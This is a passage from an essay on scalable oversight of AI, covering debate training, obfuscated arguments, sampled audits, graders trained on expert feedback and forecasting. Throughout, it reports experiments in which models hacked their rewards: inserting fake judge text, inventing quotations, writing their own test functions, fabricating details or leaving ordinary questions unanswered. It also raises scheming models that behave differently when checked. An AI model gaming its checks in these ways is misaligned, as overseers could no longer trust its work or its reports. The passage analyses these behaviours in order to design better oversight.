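Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did train them. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

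When the judge saw only the author's solution, its approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The author had learned to insert text written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 minus the author's. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key. The performance gap recovered was therefore

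$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The two-point gain is modest. It probably matters more that accuracy then stayed near its peak, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the author's solution. Letting the author reply partly offset this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

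Another of their experiments suggests that knowing the truth may not be enough to convince a judge. They gave the critic the correct labels during training, and it quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge.

### Errors that neither side can find

In the dam debate, the critic knew about page 212. *Debate update*, by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, examines cases where the critic knows that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. In debates about physics problems with human debaters and human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument out of plausible steps, at least one of which was false, without either side knowing which. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

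They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors smaller than itself with a test that doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater replies that no factor lies below some number X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors.

The error in the dam report could be hard to find in the same way. Suppose the report consists of 1,000 small claims, one of which is false, and the critic has good reason to think the dam will fail but can't say which claim is wrong. The critic can only tell the official that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound report. If the official examines ten claims at random, the chance that they include the false one is 1%.

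Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. They believe the problem also limits amplification, since it too relies on finding flaws in large arguments by following small parts of them.

Theorists have since found partial answers. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which loses much of the advantage of following a single path.

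Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid this by changing the critic's job. The author still splits the conclusion into claims, but the critic only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The author must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the critic can give low estimates that the author can't reliably fault, and the author loses. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem.)

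The method also rejects some sound arguments. If all 1,000 claims in the dam report have to be true, and each is independently 99.99% likely, the report has a 90% chance of being right. At 99.9% each, the chance is 37%. No official can tell those two levels of confidence apart, so the method rejects reports that depend on the difference. It accepts only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their claims change slightly.

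*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. In its protocol, honesty is the best strategy on each question, not just on average. For example, suppose the dam report relies on a model of seepage, and everyone agrees that the model is sound if most of 99 published studies support it. The report's author says 66 do. If the model is unsound, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random will catch a false claim at least a quarter of the time.

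If checking a study means examining another 99 claims of the same kind, and so on through three levels, the critic has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of following a false claim to the last level. Repeating the debate about 190 times would raise the chance of catching the author to 95%. Examining every claim would mean judging about 970,000 of them.

But if the author says that only 50 studies support the model, one false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, and the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic win by showing that the argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers.

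In theory, the original dam report should now lose because one wrong table would invalidate its conclusion, and its author should learn to write a report that supports the conclusion in several ways.

### Evidence that shares a mistake

The author could estimate seepage from laboratory samples, from boreholes and from the record of a neighbouring dam, so that a misplaced decimal point in one estimate would not decide the result. But if all three estimates used the same faulty map of the rock, they could all be wrong, and the report would seem much more reliable than it was.

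Bowkis and colleagues think that existing scalable oversight methods can't handle this satisfactorily. Most combine the answers to small questions using a simple rule, such as "the conclusion holds if every step holds". That isn't enough for an overall safety assessment, whose findings may depend on one another. A group of papers can share a weakness even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing pairs wouldn't reveal it. The majority rule for the 99 studies also doesn't address this question, because everyone accepts the rule before the debate starts.

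A critic can help by pointing out that all three estimates depend on one map, but only if it has information about the map. Another idea from Bowkis and colleagues, so far only a proposal, is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies designed to carry as much of the information as possible. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would be the score. People would then have fewer results to combine.

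Their other objection is that the small questions can themselves be hard to judge. Somebody assessing whether a new AI agent is scheming might have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model. Experts could disagree about that even after hours of debate, whereas the official only had to compare two figures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is the case in safety research.

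### The first assistant

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. The plan requires the first agent not to be scheming, and a fault in that agent can spread to all its successors. This looks circular, because people need a trustworthy assistant to find out whether an assistant is trustworthy.

Scalable oversight is less circular if the first assistant, A₀, has a job that is easy enough for people to check. People can verify that A₀ compares tables accurately, so they can verify its training for that job. Passing these checks is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence about motives, since a scheming assistant might compare tables accurately until it mattered.

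Debate requires less trust, because the critic is rewarded for exposing the author's errors. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the author to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They regard this as a mild test, since training may override an instruction more easily than a learned aim. The author and critic were also the same model, so they could miss the same errors.

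Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how far a chain of overseers could reach. They treat oversight as a game and give each player an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. In the standard formula, a player who is x points ahead wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

Elasky and colleagues measured how performance depended on general ability in four games, including debate. They report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but that success in all four games fell as the overseen system got stronger.

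A developer can try to narrow the gap by going in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, but adding steps doesn't always make oversight safer. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, and the rules of debate are worth 300 points to the honest side. A single step succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time. These numbers are made up, but Engels and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off and calculated the best number of steps under various conditions.

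### Untrained raters and string theory

Carlsmith doubts that help can make up for a very large lack of knowledge. He imagines a giant team of ordinary workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judging new research in string theory. Even if they split the work into pieces and listened to AI systems debate each one, they would still seem poorly placed to judge the research. Human string theorists might be in the same position if AI produced string theory far beyond their own.

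A supporter of debate would reply that nobody on the team has to understand string theory, because each debate ends in a small question that anyone can answer. Barnes and Christiano give a reason to doubt that every debate will end that way. Experts often rely on concepts and intuitions built up over years, so they may have good grounds for being 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson can check step by step. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also warns that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond the judge's reasoning. It proposes that AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement, so that the result depends less on a person catching a mistake.

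Carlsmith's doubt applies mainly to work far above the judge's level. He thinks automating safety research only requires AI as good as the best human researchers, and that human experts with AI help have a much better chance of judging work at that level.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025 that developers had not yet met the hard version of the problem. He wrote that people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that AI help was useful only because the records of a model's work were so long. He expects this to change once models do things too complex for people to understand, and he thinks oversight will then have to work without correct answers to check it against.

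A year later, the Riemann proof is too long for anyone to review directly, although a program can check it. Hubinger's point probably still applies to most work that lacks such a program. If it does, developers can for now test oversight methods against what careful reviewers find. But any success would come from cases that the reviewers could have checked without the method.

### A check or a better-informed opinion

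Whether scalable oversight can provide a verified training stage depends on what decides the verdict. In the dam debate, the official checks a table against a laboratory sheet. If the critic reliably finds errors that can be checked this way, the verdict on the whole report depends on whether the report is right, even though the official understands almost none of it. Training on such verdicts would be verified training in the full sense. Much of programming, mathematics and engineering could plausibly work this way.

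A debate about a safety assessment may instead end with someone deciding how much an experiment matters. That decision is still a form of approval, though it may be much better informed than an unaided judge's, and experts who share a mistaken assumption would still make the same error.

Experiments could settle which kind of verdict a debate produces, but the existing proofs don't, because they take the human answers at the bottom of the debate as given. The most useful evidence would be a debate method that kept a judge's verdicts almost always right on tasks with hidden answers, through long training and without a special rule for each trick the debaters discovered. An improvement from 41% to 58% falls far short of that. The method would also have to hold up when people deliberately tried to defeat it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection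 of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Finally, the method would have to succeed on fuzzy questions that researchers settled only later, since maths problems and detective stories don't test the judgements that safety assessments need.

A method that passed all these tests could count as a check for tasks similar to those tested. For a question that no expert has been able to settle, the developer would still have to assume that the method would also be reliable there.

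## Partial verification and how much of it is enough

The third reply, which attacks premise 2, is that a developer who can't check everything may still be able to check something, and that this could be enough. Nobody checks all of a professional's training either. Junior surgeons tie many knots that no senior surgeon inspects, and some patients move away before anyone learns how they recovered. If people can become good surgeons on such patchy feedback, it seems too strict to say that a task has no verified training stage just because most attempts at it go unchecked.

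Suppose a model writes hundred-page reports recommending which compound a drug company should develop, and a pharmacologist needs a week to check one properly. The developer could:

- check a sample thoroughly, by picking one report in 20 at random and giving it the full week
- check part of every report, for example by having a program recalculate the statistics
- rule out some wrong answers, by asking a heart specialist which compounds would endanger patients' hearts, even if the specialist can't tell which of the others is best
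- score reports against results, either by waiting for clinical trials or by asking about a choice that some company faced years ago and withholding what happened next

### When misleading work stops paying

Suppose a misleading report earns b more approval than an honest one if nobody catches it, and costs P if somebody does. Reviewers check a report with probability f, and a check exposes a misleading report with probability d. On average, misleading then gains

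$$(1-fd)\,b - fd\,P$$

which is negative when

$$fd > \frac{b}{b+P}$$

Suppose a misleading report gets a reward of b = 1 if it goes uncaught and a penalty of P = 9 if it is caught. The expected reward for misleading is then negative once reviewers catch more than 10% of misleading reports. If a check exposes only half of them (d = 0.5), reviewers have to check more than 20% of all reports. If d is zero for some kind of error, perhaps because every pharmacologist trusts the same flawed toxicity test, even checking every report won't help.

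An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, fits this arithmetic well. They started with a model that cheated on about a quarter of its attempts at programming problems, for example by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. A pass earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a cheat exposed by the full set of tests −2.5. Compared with failing, a cheat gained 3 points if it got through and lost 3 if it didn't, so cheating broke even at a 50% chance of being caught. Randomly checking a third of the passing answers was not enough, and in the last ten steps of training, 46% to 56% of all answers were cheats.

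The same fraction was enough when the researchers chose where to look. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and the algorithm reinforced each attempt according to how far it beat the others. If k of K attempts pass, the boost for an undetected cheat is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

This is 3.75 for a cheat that is the only pass and 0.97 for a cheat that is one of eight passes. Li and colleagues therefore checked every pass on the problems with the fewest passes first. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many checks in total. The break-even formula assumes that all misleading work is rewarded equally, so a developer who knows where it is rewarded most can manage with fewer checks than the formula gives.

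When a caught cheat received only the score for an ordinary failure, the penalty P was zero and the break-even point was 100%. In that case, checking the problems with the fewest passes worked no better than checking problems at random.

In one experiment, a bigger penalty did not make up for fewer checks, although in theory P = 99 lowers the break-even point to 1%. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) raised the penalty as checks became rarer, which kept the expected penalty the same. Without any checks, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. Checking 2% of answers with a heavy penalty raised this only to 67.2%, while checking 20% with a penalty one-tenth the size raised it to 71.4%. Part of the reason seems to be that when penalties were rare and heavy, a few penalized answers dominated each update to the model.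 The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the "checks" were scores from larger reward models, so strictly speaking the experiment concerns correction by a better judge.

Wang and colleagues also trained models without any checks, using two reward models that couldn't verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident specifics. Models trained on it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained on it invented details much less often (17% and 30%), but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion made little difference to the score under either reward model, and such agreement didn't become more common. So when d is zero, b matters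 a great deal, because an undetectable error tends to spread if it raises approval but may just persist otherwise.

### What a clean sample shows

If 1% of a model's reports contained serious errors, 300 random checks would find none of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer whose 300 checks find no serious errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, assuming that a check always finds an error when there is one. If checks find only half of the errors, the bound rises to about 2%, and there is no bound for errors that checks never find.

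If each check takes one pharmacologist a week, 300 checks would occupy six pharmacologists for a year. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 checks with no failures, or a year's work for 600 pharmacologists.

The bound also applies only to work similar to the sample. Finding no errors in reports on heart drugs is only weak evidence that reports on cancer drugs are correct. If the developer trains the model further, the bound doesn't carry over, because the sample came from the earlier version.

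Checks that work well on average can still fail on particular kinds of task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on software tests that were too lenient but still separated correct programs from incorrect ones on average. Training didn't make errors more common overall, but close to half of the reward that leaked past the tests went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance. A developer would do better to sample each kind of task separately, though this multiplies the number of checks.

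Developers can also use thorough checks to test the judge before training starts. Rad and colleagues advise estimating early on how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, because this difference determines whether training helps. With 150 right and 150 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference is at most about 11 percentage points. This is precise enough to identify a hopeless judge, and the test takes far fewer resources than discovering the problem after training. Rad and colleagues add that, for the same difference, accepting many wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting many right ones.

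### A budget for each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that the human time needed for checks deserves more attention. He describes a case where people would eventually understand any particular action an AI system takes, but the system takes far too many actions for them to spend that long on each. He thinks this case is more central than the one people often picture, where a system does something that nobody could understand. A reviewer could work out whether a change to a large program adds a security hole, for example, but perhaps not for every change that thousands of agents submit. The developer has to decide how much human time each action gets, and that determines how subtle a problem reviewers can find.

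Suppose a developer has 10,000 hours of expert time and the model produces a million outputs. The experts could spend 36 seconds on each output, and might notice nothing, or they could spend ten hours on each of 1,000 outputs. If a ten-hour check exposes a misleading output half the time, the developer catches 0.05% of all misleading outputs, so misleading would raise the model's expected reward unless the penalty were about 2,000 times the gain. The results on rare, heavy fines suggest that such a penalty would train the model badly. Raising the catch rate above the 10% threshold would take more than two million hours.

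Shlegeris suggests that this might become easier if larger models learn more from each example, because the best way to train them could then be to use far fewer labels and spend much more on each. He treats late labels as a separate problem from having too few. Delays make training less effective while the model is changing, and agents may sit idle until a review is finished. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers who face a large volume of AI-written research may hurry and miss more.

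The problem looks more tractable when checking is thought of in terms of a budget. Shlegeris expects the first very powerful models to be not much smarter than people, and finds it implausible that they could take a dangerous action that the project couldn't expose even with its whole budget. He accepts that no budget would be enough for sufficiently subtle actions. Extra time also doesn't correct a mistake that all the experts share, such as the former belief in the aether.

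### Using the experts to improve the grader

A developer can get more out of limited expert time by using it to train a cheaper grader. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a model against a weak AI grader for a while, collect an expert's written feedback on the model's latest work, update the grader with that feedback, and then resume training. They tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small model that wrote short stories, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for alignment research experiments.

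The table shows the performance gap recovered, where 100% means doing as well as a model trained directly on the expert's scores. It also shows how many times fewer expert assessments each method needed than direct training.

| Grader | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
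| Retrained on expert feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With up to 20 times fewer assessments, retraining still closed about 80% of the gap on stories. The first row makes the weak grader look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used the expert to decide when to stop training.

When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the expert's numerical scores alone, the model began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Over-optimisation took much longer to begin when the grader had also learned from the expert's written critiques.

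A stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5, stood in for the human expert, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice. The top score measures how highly the expert rated the experiment plans, not how well the experiments worked. The method addresses a shortage of good judgement, but if the expert overrated plans of a certain kind, the retrained grader would presumably learn to overrate them too.

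It also still needs a lot of expert time. Of the runs that recovered the whole gap on experiment plans, the one that needed the least expert time began with 3,000 expert assessments. A human expert who spent a day on each would need about 12 years.

### Checking parts and ruling things out

Checking only part of each output takes less work, but the unchecked part can get worse during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small model trained to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, with a checker that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a correct ending but a wrong beginning. During training, the reward rose while the share of fully correct answers fell, because copying the hint was enough to pass the check. When the researchers added full checks, even with a probability of 25%, correctness rose and copying declined.

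Partial checks of this kind are easy to mistake for complete ones. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer wants valid reasoning, comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one gives a false pass when flawed steps lead to the right answer. In the drug reports, a program could confirm all the statistics even if the argument built on them was poor. A partial check is safest when a mistake in the unchecked part would also change the checked part, as a wrong measurement early in an engineering calculation usually changes the final figure. It is less safe in the digit task, where the beginning could be completely wrong without affecting the end.

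Another kind of partial knowledge is knowing that an answer is wrong. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the cause isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use this kind of knowledge to score AI on questions that no single specialist could answer. Each question has K possible answers, one for each specialism. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that field. Most of the time the specialist says no, which rules out one option.

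Avoiding that option is weak evidence of being right. With four options, a model that was always wrong would still avoid the ruled-out one two-thirds of the time on average. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids it, the model's accuracy is approximately

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

A model that avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions is right about 70% of the time. The developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "not my field" labels as full answers to measure accuracy with the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. In this example, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many.

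Yin and colleagues used such scores to choose among automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks. But they produced the labels from known answers instead of recruiting specialists, so they didn't test how reliable a real specialist's "no" would be. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. That is realistic for a fault in a large computer system, where the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is theirs, but nobody could write such a list for a national economic strategy. Ruling out dangerous compounds would help the drug company, but it would still have to choose among the safe ones, which is the hardest part of the task to check.

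### Questions that resolve

Some judgements become checkable with time. A forecast that a central bank will raise interest rates by March will turn out right or wrong, however persuasive the forecaster was. Developers don't always have to wait for the outcome. If a model's training text ends in January, a developer can ask it in July to forecast events from February to June, and score thousands of these forecasts at once. Waiting then doesn't limit the number of rounds of learning, provided that the answers haven't leaked into anything the model can read.

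Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on finished research, which could serve in the same way here. A model could predict the results of a completed project, or pick the project up from its notes and code and have its work compared with that of the people who actually continued it. Bowkis and colleagues also propose scoring forecasts of interdependent events. This would directly test the ability to combine related evidence, which an overall safety assessment needs.

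AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). A year before the contest, the forecaster de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgement in August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a separate comparison, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The remaining gap could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

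It isn't clear how much of this progress came from training on resolved questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, which suggests that much of the progress came from general ability. Either way, people can tell that the systems are good only by testing them on resolved questions.

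It is harder to tell whether skill on questions that resolve in months justifies trust in forecasts about decades. The Economist asks whether there are limits to forecasting that neither people nor AI can pass, in an article that the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list published as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026). Even well short of such limits, short-term success can hide a serious weakness. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an upheaval that overturns the assumptions behind a forecast, such as a major war or a new technology. An upheaval would affect about 0.5% of three-month questions, but the chance of at least one over 30 years is 45%. A forecaster who ignored upheavals could therefore have an excellent record on short questions and be badly overconfident on long ones.

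A developer could test longer forecasts by training a model only on text written before 1990 and asking it about 2020. But the answers to a thousand such questions would depend on the same few unexpected events, including the collapse of the Soviet Union and the spread of the internet, so they would provide far fewer than a thousand independent checks. It is probably better to extend the horizon gradually, from months to one year and then three, and measure how quickly accuracy declines. This could justify some trust in forecasts slightly longer than those tested, but a 30-year strategy would extend far beyond that range.

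Strategies also depend on harder questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a reform, compared with what would happen otherwise. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on questions with an "if" in them than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists he spoke to expect gradual improvement. Finding out whether a reform *caused* the result is harder still, since nobody can rerun the country without it. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

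Good forecasters can also fail on a whole subject. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Alpöge used Claude to produce a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November. A strategy for the coming decades would depend heavily on the speed of AI progress, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

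### When a partial stage can do the job

Partial verification can support training only if the checks can find every important kind of error that approval might reward. Paying for longer checks helps with errors that a careful expert would find in a week but not in a minute, though not with errors the expert would make too.

The model also has to work in the same way whether or not anyone checks. Otherwise, finding no errors in a sample is evidence only about the checked work. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose that an AI auditor screen every answer and pass suspicious ones to an expert, who also reviews a random share of the rest. The random selection happens after the answer is final, and neither the model nor the auditor can see it. If the auditor flags 60% of misleading answers and the expert reviews 5% of the answers it doesn't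 flag, the expert sees 62% of the misleading ones. If the auditor flags none, the expert still sees 5%. Every error therefore has some chance of reaching the expert, although the expert may not recognise it. The auditor's success rate can also change as both AI systems adapt.

The checked sample has to resemble the rest of the work, even as the model changes. Ye and Benton found that a grader trained only on the starting model's stories could not recover the whole performance gap, while graders updated on later stories could. For the same reason, developers can't check only the tasks that are easiest to check and assume that the others are similar.

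A developer could plausibly meet these conditions for legal memos, reviews of medical research and most software, where errors take a lot of work to find but can be understood. Premise 2 is too strict for such work, which may be a large share of what people want from AI. The conditions are much harder to meet for a safety assessment of a more capable system. Reviewers may share a crucial mistake, the system may behave differently under test, and earlier systems may be too different to serve as a sample. Surgeons can manage with incomplete checks partly because their worst mistakes, such as those that cause a patient to return with bleeding, tend to show up even when nobody is looking for them.
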